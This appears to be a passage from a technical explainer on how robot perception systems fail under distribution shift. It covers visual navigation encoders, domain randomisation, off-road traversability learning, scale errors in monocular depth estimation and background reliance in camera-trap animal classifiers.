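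DINOv2 did better here than in the photo-studio experiment. An agent that used it with the same learning algorithm as the agent that confused its beds reached 72% of goals after a change of surfaces. Another agent, which used DINOv2 and planned ahead with a learned model of its world, reached 83% after all the changes together, down from 99%. The two studies differ too much in their agents, tasks and training for us to tell why DINOv2 did better in this one.

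### Why randomised scenery lowered success

An obvious remedy is domain randomisation, which the Spot team had used for camera tilt. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested whether enough variation in the simulator would make the real world look to the network like one more variant. They covered simulated tables, floors and objects with random plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, and varied the lights and camera. A network trained only on these crude images could locate objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 centimetres.

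In the photo-studio experiment, adding randomisation to the training of the action network lowered average success in unseen scenes from 63.6% to 54.3%. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues attribute the drop to the floors. Floor colour varied between the randomised scenes, but each floor was a single colour. The policy could therefore stop relying on any particular colour and still learn that clear ground is uniform. That rule fails on patterned floors, which the randomised scenes never included.

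Results by type of floor are available for policies that used the SimCLR encoder, with and without randomisation:

| Policy | Unseen scenes, plain floor | Unseen scenes, textured floor |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no randomisation | 51.1% | 45.7% |
| SimCLR, randomised over the encoder's training scenes | 44.9% | 30.0% |
| SimCLR, randomised over other scenes | 52.5% | 42.2% |
| New method, no randomisation | 77.7% | 49.4% |

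Randomising over the encoder's own training scenes lowered performance by 6 points on plain floors and 16 on textured ones, which fits the explanation. Randomising over other scenes made little difference on either floor type. The paper does not break down the fall from 63.6% to 54.3% by floor type, so the explanation is plausible but untested for the new method.

The bottom row shows that the new method has much the same weakness. It too had not been trained on textured floors, and its success dropped by 28 points on one. Its lead over plain SimCLR shrank from 27 points to less than 4, while results varied by 11 to 13 points between runs. The two methods are therefore too close to separate on textured floors, although Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues describe the new one as clearly outperforming SimCLR.

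Randomisation works when it covers the change that matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*, trained a humanoid robot on computer-generated views of real rooms and tested its walking in simulation under altered lighting and camera settings. It succeeded 41% of the time without randomisation, 48% when training varied only the camera, 87% when it varied only the lighting, and 90% when it varied both. The engineers in that test knew which changes were coming, but engineers preparing a robot for an unknown place have to guess which changes to include. The photo-studio team did not include patterned floors.

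Randomly altering the colours of finished images is easier than altering the scene, but Srivastava and colleagues found no reliable gain from it. When the surfaces, lighting and sky changed, agents trained with and without this step both succeeded 52% of the time.

### Ten trials on a real robot

Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues also put their policy on a real wheeled robot, a Limo Pro, with no further training. Over ten trials, it succeeded 60% of the time indoors and 40% outdoors.

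If the ten trials were split evenly, the robot succeeded in three of five runs in one setting and two of five in the other, a difference of one run. The 95% confidence intervals are about 15% to 95% for three of five and 5% to 85% for two of five. Even ten trials in each setting, at the same success rates, would leave intervals of roughly 26% to 88% and 12% to 74%. These results are compatible with the robot doing better outdoors, or much worse. The team calls the test a proof of concept, which seems right.

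Most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacle that the robot had not met in training, such as a small square kerb outdoors. An encoder that ignores ground colour doesn't help with an object that was missing from every training scene. The robot also sometimes reversed near the goal instead of turning round, which the team attributes to a reward that penalised reversing and turning equally.

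### Removing appearance or adding places

An earlier experiment removed the appearance of the scene more directly. In *Invariance is Key to Generalization*, Ai, Wu and Hsu (2023) trained a policy entirely in simulated indoor scenes and gave it the processed output of two existing vision models instead of colour images. One model estimated the distance to every surface, and the other labelled what was in view. A fixed list then reduced the labels to obstacle, free space or neither, so that trees and cars became obstacles, and rugs and pavements became free space.

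On a real Spot robot, this policy succeeded 100% of the time in a laboratory, 80% in a corridor, 100% on a pavement and 80% on grassland. A policy trained on raw colour images scored 0%, 0%, 40% and 20% in the same places. With the simulated tests included, the first policy averaged 88% and the raw-image policy 26%. The real-world rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five runs per place, so the individual figures are rough, but the overall gap is large. The raw-image policy failed even in new rooms, as CLIP-ResNet did in the photo-studio experiment.

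The policy needed both kinds of information. With estimated distances alone, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time on the pavement, where the edge of the path is marked more by a change in material than by a change in shape. With obstacle labels alone, it struggled among the trees on the grassland, because a label does not show whether a tree is small and near or large and far.

Ai and colleagues also measured how different the training and test places looked to the policy. They trained a simple classifier to tell inputs from the two places apart and computed 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error rate. The result is 2 if the classifier is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance. Between the simulator and the pavement, the figure was 1.99 for raw images and 1.17 for the obstacle labels, which correspond to error rates of 0.25% and about 21%. They attribute the better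 performance to this smaller gap. But it can't be the whole explanation, because on the grassland the robot succeeded four times as often with distances and labels together as with raw images, even though the figures were nearly equal, at 1.82 and 1.80.

The alternative is to keep the colour images and train in many more places. Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strongly an irrelevant cue, such as the viewpoint, can indicate the right action when a training set combines two collections with nothing in common. The strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 4/(C + 4), where C is the variety of cues and tasks within each collection, measured in bits and added across the two. In their robot demonstration, each collection had one viewpoint and one instruction, so C is 0, the strength is 1, and the viewpoint completely predicts the instruction. If each collection had eight equally common viewpoints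 and eight instructions, C would be 12 and the strength would fall to 0.25. Overlap between the collections weakens the cue further.

In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of varied training locations on a large scale. They trained policies to imitate people who had steered small pavement robots over the internet, using 3,600 hours of driving from 153 locations, including cities, suburbs, parks, campuses and rural areas. They then tested the robots in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, in places not included in the training data.

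For comparison, the team trained a separate policy for each test site on 25 hours of driving there. These policies tended to ignore the goal and repeat the route in their training data. In Wuhan, where the test route crosses the same central spot several times with different goals, the robot often took the wrong path. The site-specific policies needed 1.86 interventions per 100 metres on average, while the policy trained on 153 other places needed 0.86. Adding data from the test sites to the data from those 153 places lowered the rate only to 0.67.

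Each doubling of the number of places cut failures by about 15%. At that rate, halving the failures takes about 20 times as many places. More hours from the same places hardly helped, and the benefit seemed to stop at about two hours per place. All the driving was outdoors, so the study does not show how much training in a variety of indoor places would help a robot on a street.

The choice of encoder also mattered much less than in the photo studio. With training data from 32 locations, Suomela and colleagues found very little difference between two pre-trained encoders, Theia and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. One possible reason is that a policy trained in 32 places gains little from learning rules about how any one of them looks, whichever encoder it uses. A comparison of two strong encoders is weak evidence for this explanation, and no one has run the photo-studio test with 32 studios.

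## Off-road robots that take tall grass for a wall

Ignoring the colour of surfaces helped robots in unfamiliar rooms, but outdoors a robot that relies only on shape stops in front of tall grass it could walk through, because its software treats anything that sticks up from the ground as an obstacle. The main remedy is to have the robot learn by contact which ground it can cross. Some robots now do this within minutes of arriving somewhere new, but a robot that has learned to walk through grass may also walk into a log hidden in it.

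### The height rule

A robot with a lidar or a depth camera often combines its readings into an elevation map, a grid in which each cell stores the height of the surface. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) describes the classical method, in which software computes features such as slope, roughness and step height from the lidar readings and uses them to calculate how hard each place is to cross. For example, if a robot can climb a step of 20 centimetres, the software marks a cell 60 centimetres above its neighbours as blocked.

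Treating anything that rises from the ground as an obstacle is a sound rule in a building, because floors are flat and nearly everything that rises from them is a wall, a piece of furniture or a person, none of which a robot should push through. But the robot's map stores height but not stiffness, so a clump of grass and a concrete block of the same height produce the same entry.

Engineers often write the height rule by hand, but training in a built-up place can produce a very similar rule. Ruetz, Lawrance and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments*, trained networks to judge whether a 35-kilogram tracked robot could pass through each 10-centimetre cube of a lidar map. They trained one network at an industrial site in Australia, among sheds, posts, guard rails and barrels, and the others in sparse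 or dense forest. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones.

| Trained in | Tested at industrial site | Tested in sparse forest | Tested in dense forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial site | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sparse forest | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Dense forest | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The network trained at the industrial site was almost useless in dense forest, but the one trained in dense forest did about as well at the industrial site as the network trained there. Ruetz and colleagues call this surprising. A likely reason is that passable ground at the industrial site was flat and most things standing on it were rigid, so the training data contained little evidence against the height rule. In the forest, trunks stood among leaves and brambles, and a network could score well only by separating rigid things from soft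 ones, which also works for posts and barrels. The study did not examine which rules the networks had learned, so this explanation is a guess.

The lidar map recorded how often laser beams passed through objects, which is a cue to softness because beams pass through grass and leaves more often than through a trunk. This cue was probably of little use at the industrial site but very useful in the forest.

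Recent robots still make this error. *Omni-Perception* (2025) describes a legged robot that, in a narrow passage, registered the grass on its left as a dangerous obstacle. It moved quickly away into the grass on its right, where it registered everything around it as dangerous, and the run failed.

### BADGR and 42 hours of driving

*BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) replaced the height rule with predictions learned from a robot's own driving. The 17-kilogram wheeled robot drove itself, changing its speed and direction randomly but smoothly. When it hit something, it backed up, turned and carried on, though a person sometimes had to rescue it, for instance after it flipped over.

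Software then labelled each moment of the recordings with the robot's position, whether it had collided and whether the ride was bumpy. In town, any object the lidar detected close by counted as a collision, which kept the robot from damaging property. Off-road, that rule would have labelled grass as an obstacle, so the team used motion sensors to detect when the robot had been stopped.

A neural network learned from these labels to predict, given the current camera image, what would happen if the robot made a particular series of movements. To plan, the robot generated many candidate series and scored each one for predicted collisions, bumpiness and progress towards the goal. It combined them into one plan, giving higher-scoring series more weight, then made the first movement and planned again.

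BADGR's robot collected 34 hours of data in an urban area and 8 hours off-road. Kahn and colleagues compared BADGR with a planner that steered by lidar, running each method five times from each of five starting points. In the urban area, both reached the goal in all 25 runs, but BADGR's average bumpiness was 8.7, compared with 13.3 for the lidar planner, because BADGR kept to paved paths. Off-road, the lidar planner hardly ever crashed, but in tall grass it sometimes turned a full circle without detecting an open direction and stopped. BADGR almost always reached the goal, and on average got there 1.2 times as fast.

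The comparison puts geometric planning at a disadvantage because the lidar scanned only a single plane. Kahn and colleagues accept that a three-dimensional scanner could in principle detect paths and bumps, but point out that shape would still be an imperfect guide. Tall grass, for example, has a rougher shape than gravel but gives a smoother ride.

BADGR was slow to adapt to a new place. In one test, a version trained in one area collided on every run in another. After the robot drove there for three more hours and was retrained from scratch on all the data, it succeeded on every run. A version trained only on the three new hours of data mostly failed, so the data from the first area was still useful.

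### Wild Visual Navigation and two minutes of walking

Wild Visual Navigation cut this time to minutes. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, built it for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, extended it to several cameras. A person steers the robot over ground it can cross, and the system compares the commanded velocity with the velocity the robot achieves:

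v_error = ½[(v̄ₓ − vₓ)² + (v̄ᵧ − vᵧ)²]

τ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(v_error − v_thr)])

v̄ is the commanded velocity and v the actual one. The score τ runs from 0 for impassable ground to 1 for easy ground, and v_thr is the error at which it equals 0.5. A robot told to walk forward at 1 metre per second has an error of 0.005 if it manages 0.9, and 0.32 if it manages only 0.2. Grass that doesn't slow the robot therefore scores well, however tall it is.

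The system projects these scores back onto pictures taken before the robot reached each spot, so it can match how the ground looked with how the robot later moved over it. While the robot walks, a small network learns to predict the scores from image features. The features come from DINO, an image model related to the DINOv2 encoder in the photo-studio experiment. DINO already gives similar features to similar surfaces, so the small network can learn about grass from a few patches.

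In an Oxford park, the system's map of passable ground was very poor after 21 seconds of training, but after two minutes it separated dirt from trees. In a woodland with high grass, a person steered the robot for two minutes, and it then reached all eight of its goals, several of which were placed behind trees to make the task harder. The team also compared the system's maps with those of two geometric methods, one based on height and slope and the other a trained network that received only the shape of the terrain. All three marked trees as impassable, but the geometric methods also marked the high grass as impassable, which appeared as spikes in the elevation map. The maps in this comparison were made while a person steered, and no geometric planner attempted the eight goals.

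Mattamala and colleagues also steered a robot from a laboratory in Tübingen to the outdoors while the system learned. After 8 metres the system recognised the laboratory floor as passable, and it later did the same for paved paths and a small field. The geometric map failed to distinguish trees from soft vegetation in the field. It had made the opposite mistake indoors, where it showed windows and closed glass doors as open.

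Frey and colleagues argue that robots need to learn on site because accuracy fell when they trained the system in one landscape and tested it in another, but the results varied by landscape. A network trained in a fir forest scored 82% there and 76% both on a hillside and in grassland. But the network trained on the hillside scored 82% in the grassland, where the network trained there scored 78%. Some places provide better training than others, as with Ruetz's industrial site and forests, and a robot trained in a good one may have less to learn when it reaches a new place.

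### Adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Ruetz and colleagues had a person deliberately drive their robot into trees and bushes, recording a collision only when the robot could go no further. A new network trained on the robot itself with less than eight minutes of this data scored 0.63 in dense forest, compared with 0.70 for the best network trained there beforehand. The robot then drove between waypoints, pushing through a thick bramble bush and grass as high as its camera. *Watch Your STEPP* (2025) reports a legged robot that walked through tall grass, avoided trees and found its way through indoor mazes.

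Training a network on new terrain can make it worse on terrain it learned earlier. When Ruetz and colleagues trained the dense-forest network further at the industrial site, its score there rose from 0.69 to 0.81, but its score in dense forest fell from 0.70 to 0.36. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) limited this forgetting by storing 200 image features from earlier terrain and mixing them into later training. This raised the overlap between predicted and actual terrain areas from 8% to 33%.

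The same study found that speed is a flawed way to score the ground, because a robot may keep up its speed on sand while its motors work much harder. Hindel and colleagues instead compared all the robot's internal sensor readings with those from five minutes on smooth ground. In one test area, their routes for Spot took 7.0 units of effort, a measure based on motor current and distance, compared with 9.6 for routes from Wild Visual Navigation and 10.0 for straight lines.

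Whether ground is passable also depends on the robot. A wheeled Husky drove over low branches on a forest floor with little trouble, but Spot's legs got caught in them. Their learned maps reflected this difference, and the Husky cut through the trees while Spot went around on gravel. Moving a map from one robot to the other is a concept shift, because the correct answer for the same image of the ground changes.

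Other recent systems need less equipment or human labelling, or look further ahead. *FLINT* (2026) runs on one camera and an ordinary processor. Its best versions learned from ground the robot had driven over and needed fewer interventions than a version trained on human labels. This was mainly because they extended the "passable" label from the robot's track to the rest of the same surface. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues trained a system on overhead images, aerial lidar and 1,130 kilometres of human driving. On seven real routes, their robot needed about 85% fewer interventions than one that planned using only its own sensors.

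### A log in the grass

Stopping at all tall grass does keep a robot from hitting objects hidden in it. Číhala, Sarga and colleagues (2026) tested this hazard in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots*, using a robot that climbs obstacles on four movable tracks, called flippers. They hid a log in tall grass, and the best controller that relied on an elevation map got stuck on it.

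Better training would not have solved this, because a camera or lidar detects the top of the grass whether or not there is a log below. If grass hides a log in one place out of a hundred, a network can at best learn that grass is passable 99% of the time. Číhala and colleagues add that the grass would also block the view of a sensor under the robot's body, and that radar that can penetrate foliage is bulky and gives a coarse picture.

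Their own controller uses no map and reacts when the robot gets stuck. If the robot's commanded speed is above 0.1 metres per second but its position has varied by less than about 2 millimetres over half a second, all four flippers push down and lift its body. If the robot is still stuck after eight seconds, the flippers rise before the next attempt. This got the robot over the log. It would be less useful at a hidden ditch, where the robot might fall in before it stopped moving.

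A robot can also use contact to detect trouble before it gets stuck. *Feeling the Force* (2025) presents a sensor that measures how hard plants push back as a robot moves into them. A planner can then compare the resulting map of forces with what the robot can push through. In the reported trials, the sensor gave reliable readings in vegetation of different densities, but researchers had not yet systematically checked them against true values.

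### Unfamiliar ground and the cost of caution

A hidden log looks like ordinary grass, but some hazards look unlike anything in training, and a system can treat those with caution. Wild Visual Navigation does so with a second network, which learns to compress and reconstruct the image features of ground the robot has walked on. It reconstructs familiar ground well and unfamiliar things, such as trees or sky, badly. If L is the reconstruction error of a patch, and μ and σ are the mean and spread of the errors on walked ground, the system's confidence that the patch is familiar is 1 when L is below μ, and otherwise

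c = exp[−(L − μ)² / 2(k_σσ)²]

Training pushes the score of every unvisited patch towards "impassable" with a weight of 1 − c. Raising the setting k_σ lowers this weight, so the system accepts new ground more readily. For a patch whose error is four standard deviations above the mean, the weight is 0.86 when k_σ is 2 and 0.59 when k_σ is 3.

In the park, the team trained the robot on a footpath for less than two minutes and had it follow the path. For one of three runs, they raised k_σ from 2 to 3 and the accepted false-positive rate from 15% to 30%. In that run, the robot left the path for similar-looking patches of mud, and a person had to correct it. Because both settings changed together, the run doesn't show which one was responsible.

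In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation network for a full-size off-road vehicle on roughly half of a four-hour collection of expert driving. They then tested it on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course that included traffic cones, which were not in the training data. The network planned a path straight through the cones. A second system, which used a hand-designed cost formula, did not sufficiently distinguish them from the tall vegetation beside them. After training among soft plants, these systems made the reverse of the indoor error, in which a robot takes tall grass for a wall.

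The network predicts a range of possible penalties for driving over each patch of ground, and the remedy was to plan for the high end of that range. Suppose a familiar patch of rough grass has a certain penalty of 3, while an unfamiliar object has an 80% chance of a penalty of 1 and a 20% chance of a penalty of 9. The object's average penalty is 2.6, so a planner that uses averages drives into it. The average of the worst 20% of outcomes, a measure called the conditional value at risk, is 9, so a planner that uses this figure goes round the object through the grass. The vehicle became more cautious when it was moving fast, and less cautious when it was barely making progress so that it wouldn't stop for good.

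| Method | Collisions | All interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, average | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned costs, with caution | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |

Caution reduced the learned system's speed by about 6%, adding about 20 seconds over the course. The cautious system was 14% slower than the hand-designed formula. Two fewer collisions on a single course is weak evidence for a general rate, although the cones show how the method avoided at least one of them.

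## Depth estimators that judge a street by the scale of a room

A depth estimator is a network that predicts the distance to the surface in each pixel of an ordinary photograph. Spot measured distances with its depth cameras, but an estimator infers them partly from what it learned about the usual sizes of things. If it learned those sizes in rooms, it may get a street's shape right but misjudge its size. By 2026, single models handled ordinary rooms and driving scenes about equally well, but they still failed on scenes with few clues to size, such as an empty table.

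### Why one photograph cannot fix a distance

The height of an object in a photograph is

h = fH/Z

where H is the object's real height, Z its distance from the camera, and f the focal length, which sets how much the camera magnifies. With f in pixels, h is in pixels too. If f is 500, a stool 0.5 metres high at a distance of 2 metres spans 500 × 0.5/2 = 125 pixels. A tree 5 metres high at 20 metres spans 500 × 5/20, which is also 125. If everything in a scene were ten times as large and ten times as far away, the photograph would not change. The camera adds a second ambiguity, because with f at 1,000 the stool spans 125 pixels from 4 metres away.

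A photograph contains better evidence about relative depth, such as whether one object is twice as far away as another, than about metric depth, the distance in metres. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RSA*, describe any choice of scale as a bias, which typically comes from the training data. If the stool and the tree looked identical, moving from one to the other would be a concept shift. Real photographs usually contain something that separates the two cases, such as a car or a door handle, but like the dimple on the apples, it helps only if the network uses it.

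### Errors in each direction

Two datasets dominate this research. NYU Depth v2 contains photographs of rooms, with distances up to 10 metres. KITTI contains street scenes photographed from a car, and researchers usually ignore anything beyond 80 metres. A network that was trained only on NYU and never predicts more than 10 metres would underestimate the distance to a car 40 metres away by at least 75%.

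Researchers score depth estimators by average relative error (the size of the error divided by the true distance) and by the percentage of correct pixels, meaning those whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

Monodepth2, a network trained on KITTI's driving videos, gets 87.7% of pixels right on KITTI. *DevNet* (2022) reports that it got 41.5% right in rooms from NYU, with an average error of 39%. Researchers normally use the true depths to correct the overall scale of such a network's predictions before scoring them. If the 39% was computed this way, it excludes the error in scale, and the network also got the shape of the rooms wrong.

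In *ZoeDepth*, Bhat, Birkl and colleagues (2023) report a clearer error of scale. They trained one version of their model to predict distances in metres using only KITTI. It got 86.4% of pixels right on computer-generated street scenes, but only 0.3% on a set of mostly close-up outdoor photographs, where its average error was 192%. An underestimate can be wrong by at most 100%, so the model must have placed much of each scene too far away. If the error had been uniform, every predicted distance would have been almost three times the true one. Both sets showed outdoor scenes, so the difference in accuracy came from the range of distances.

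One version of the model, which learned to estimate distances in metres only from NYU rooms, got 95.5% of pixels right on NYU but 37.6% in another set of real interiors. In computer-generated interiors, where the test included distances up to 80 metres, it got 29.2% right. Training on rooms can therefore transfer badly even to other interiors. These results don't show how the model would perform on a street, and Bhat and colleagues' main outdoor comparison includes no model trained only on rooms.

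*Estimating Depth from RGB and Sparse Sensing* (2018) tested a model trained on indoor scenes on KITTI, giving it a few measured distances with each photograph. The results were reasonable, which suggests that the measurements supplied much of what the model lacked, but the only evidence is a set of example pictures.

### The cues a driving network uses

A network can estimate the distance to a car from its apparent size, using Z = fH/h, if it has learned how tall cars are. It can also use the point where the car touches the road. On flat ground,

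Z = fY/(y − yₕ)

where Y is the height of the camera and y − yₕ is how far below the horizon, in pixels, the contact point appears.

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which cue four published networks use to estimate distance. They cut cars out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into others, changing a car's size, its vertical position or both, as if it had moved up to three times as far away. The networks still got the distance roughly right when only the position changed, but none of the four changed its estimate when only the size changed.

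That rule suits a camera fixed to a car on a flat road. With f at 500 and the camera 1.5 metres up, a contact point 50 pixels below the horizon is 15 metres away. On a small robot with its camera at 0.5 metres, the same 50 pixels correspond to 5 metres, so a network that still used the car's camera height would place every obstacle at three times its true distance. Tilting the camera also caused errors in one network, MonoDepth. When the horizon moved in the picture, the horizon in MonoDepth's depth map moved only about 60% as far on average.

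MonoDepth missed some objects standing on the road, although the contact-point rule should in principle work for any object that stands on the ground. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the network's depth map showed flat road where they stood. Adding a black shadow underneath made both appear, though the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors. The network also detected pasted shapes that didn't resemble any real object, and used their lowest point to estimate their distance.

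In further tests, a black strip at least 13 pixels thick along the bottom of a shape was enough to bring its estimated distance within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white strip did not work, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so darkness underneath an object was a shortcut for finding obstacles.

The experiments do not show whether these rules came from the training pictures or the design of the networks. *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) examined networks trained on rooms as well as on streets, and found that they often used only some of the edges in a picture.

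### Leaving out the scale, or choosing one of two

One remedy is to predict only relative depth. Training then ignores the overall scale, so a network can learn from rooms, streets and even 3D films together. But robots need depth in metres to navigate, as *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) points out, so the scale has to come from another source.

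Zeng and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of Depth Anything, a relative-depth model, depends on fitting the scale and offset of each picture to the true depths. On the NYU dataset of rooms, 96.5% of pixels were right when they fitted each picture separately. Only 63.0% were right when they used one scale and offset for the whole dataset, so no single scale suits even a collection of rooms.

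Their own method predicts the scale from a caption that lists the objects in the picture, since cars and trees suggest tens of metres and a bed suggests a few. It reached 77.5%, and did equally well when KITTI was added to its training data. A version that predicted the scale from the picture fell from 74.9% to 71.0% with the same addition. The caption method also relies on a learned heuristic, and a toy car on a carpet would probably mislead it.

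ZoeDepth keeps metric depth but gives rooms and streets separate output stages, called heads. Bhat and colleagues first trained a shared network on relative depth from 12 datasets. They then added two small heads, one trained on NYU and the other on KITTI. Each head computes 64 possible distances for every pixel and averages them, weighted by probability. A classifier called a router sends each picture to one head.

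| Version of ZoeDepth | Average error, rooms | Average error, streets |
|---|---|---|
| Metric training on rooms only | 7.5% | not reported |
| One head for both | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Two heads, correct setting supplied | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Two heads, router trained with indoor and outdoor labels | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Two heads, router trained without labels | 10.2% | 7.5% |

The second head helped only a little, and two heads did worse than one when the router had learned without labels. Earlier designs had more trouble with mixed training. With training on both datasets, one network's indoor error rose from 9.5% to 10.9%, and two others failed to train at all.

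The close-up outdoor photographs suggest what would happen if pictures went through the wrong head, which Bhat and colleagues did not test directly. The model trained only on streets had an error of 192% on these photographs, while the two-headed model had 64%, apparently because its router sent many of them to the room head. A router that chose strictly by whether a picture was taken outdoors would have picked the worse head. Even the two-headed model got only 29.2% of pixels right, so neither head suited these pictures well.

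The router makes a single choice for the whole picture, so a wrong choice affects every distance in it. If the street head makes everything in a room three times too distant, the depth map still has a believable shape, but a robot using it would place a wall 2 metres away at 6 metres and may brake too late. The opposite error could make it stop for obstacles that are still far off. Doorways are a particular problem because one picture can contain both a room and a street.

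Some developers instead release separate indoor and outdoor models, as with the metric versions of Depth Anything V2. The user, rather than a router, then has to choose between them, and a robot has to switch models when it leaves a building.

### Supplying the focal length

The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) attributes the difficulty of metric depth to unknown cameras as well as to the different depth ranges of different settings. Metric3D handles unknown cameras by converting all its training data to one imaginary camera. In its second version, this camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the software multiplies the network's output by f/1,000, where f is the real camera's focal length in pixels. For the stool that spans 125 pixels, the network should output 4 metres, which the software scales to 2 metres if f is 500. If someone enters a focal length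 20% too long, every distance comes out 20% too long.

UniDepth can estimate the camera's settings from the photograph. It works out the viewing direction of each pixel and passes these directions to the part of the network that predicts depth. If the user knows the real settings, the newer UniDepthV2 can use those instead.

Knowing the focal length removes only one of the two ambiguities. If f is 500 pixels, an object that appears 125 pixels tall is four times as far away as it is tall, which is true of both the stool and the tree.

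### Single models in 2026

In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that each use one set of weights indoors and outdoors. Some of the models can estimate the focal length, and the researchers ran these both with and without the true value. The table gives the percentage of correct pixels for six of the models, including the metric version of Depth Anything 3 and UniK3D, which generalises UniDepth to more kinds of camera.

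| Model | Rooms, focal length estimated | Rooms, focal length given | Streets, focal length estimated | Streets, focal length given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 91.9% | 93.5% | 38.3% | 88.8% |
| MoGe-2 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 63.6% | 93.6% |
| UniDepthV2 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| UniK3D | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| FoundationGeo | 95.9% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Depth Anything 3 | cannot estimate it | 97.0% | cannot estimate it | 96.0% |

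The room images come from NYU and the street images from KITTI. When not given the true focal length, MoGe-2 placed the street scenes about 18% too near on average, and Depth Pro about 23%. Supplying the focal length removed nearly all of the average bias, so the bias came mainly from wrong estimates of the camera's focal length rather than from applying the scale of a room to a street.

The developers' figures are mostly similar to those in the table. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reports 62.9% for MoGe-2 on KITTI, and the Depth Anything 3 paper reports 96.3% for rooms and 95.3% for streets. UniK3D's paper reports 81.2% for streets, compared with 95.8% in the table, probably because the data was prepared differently for the two tests.

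A high average accuracy can hide individual pictures that are mostly wrong. Jiang and colleagues count a picture as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels are right. MoGe-3, when given the true focal length, had the lowest average failure rate across seven datasets, at 7.7%. It failed on only 0.8% of the NYU rooms and 0.3% of the KITTI streets. The failures were concentrated in DIODE, which mixes indoor and outdoor scenes, and HAMMER, a set of close-up tabletop scenes where even the best failure rate was 23.9%.

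For HAMMER, a robot arm moved a camera along the same paths twice, once with objects on the table and once without. Across the 371 matched pairs of pictures, the 11 models failed on average on 49% of the pictures of empty tables and 30% of those with objects. On the tabletop pictures that most models failed, nearly all the errors placed the scene too far away. On the ten pictures that every model failed, MoGe-2's distances were 1.6 to 4 times too long.

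A lack of tabletop training data could explain DepthVLM's failures, but not why UniDepthV2 failed more often than MoGe-2. DepthVLM, which trained on room scans and driving scenes, failed on 11% of the tabletop pictures with a typical distance above 1 metre and on all of those below 0.6 metres. UniDepthV2 had trained on close-up scenes but failed on 53% of the HAMMER pictures, compared with 24% for MoGe-2, which had no tabletop dataset in its training.

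Objects also add texture and edges, so the improvement with objects does not prove that the models use familiar sizes, a cue that the four driving networks ignored. But texture alone does not seem to help. In recordings of boards covered with posters, all 11 models underestimated distances, typically by a factor of about 2. With the same camera in an ordinary office, they got between 84% and 96% of pixels right. A poster can be printed at any size, so its contents are a poor guide to scale. But the two sets of recordings had different camera movements, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the posters caused the error.

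In 79% of failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong, so a single known length in the picture could in principle correct every distance. Metric3D v2 failed on 99.9% of the DIODE pictures even with the true focal length, because it estimated distances in nearly all of them at about one and a half times their true values. After Jiang and colleagues rescaled the estimates for each picture to match the true depths, 98.4% of pixels were right.

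## Animal recognisers that rely on the background

A network that names the animal in a photograph can do well in training by learning where each animal usually appears. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial recognition service gave to three pictures of cows. For cows in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For a picture taken on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another beach picture, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

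Beery and colleagues then tested a classifier on wildlife camera pictures and found that it made about twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones. Several training methods reduce the reliance on backgrounds when researchers know which backgrounds are misleading. On pictures from new camera sites, however, they have done little better than ordinary training.

### Familiar and new camera sites

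A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement, so nearly all its pictures share a background. Beery and colleagues collected 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal, such as bobcats, coyotes and birds. They trained a network on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten sites, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same sites and on pictures from nine other sites. They used the last site to decide when to stop training. The sites were all in one region, so they had mostly the same species.

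| What the network received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Each site had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised a particular hillside could predict the animal most common there. The overall mix was similar at the familiar and new sites, so label shift is unlikely to have caused the extra errors.

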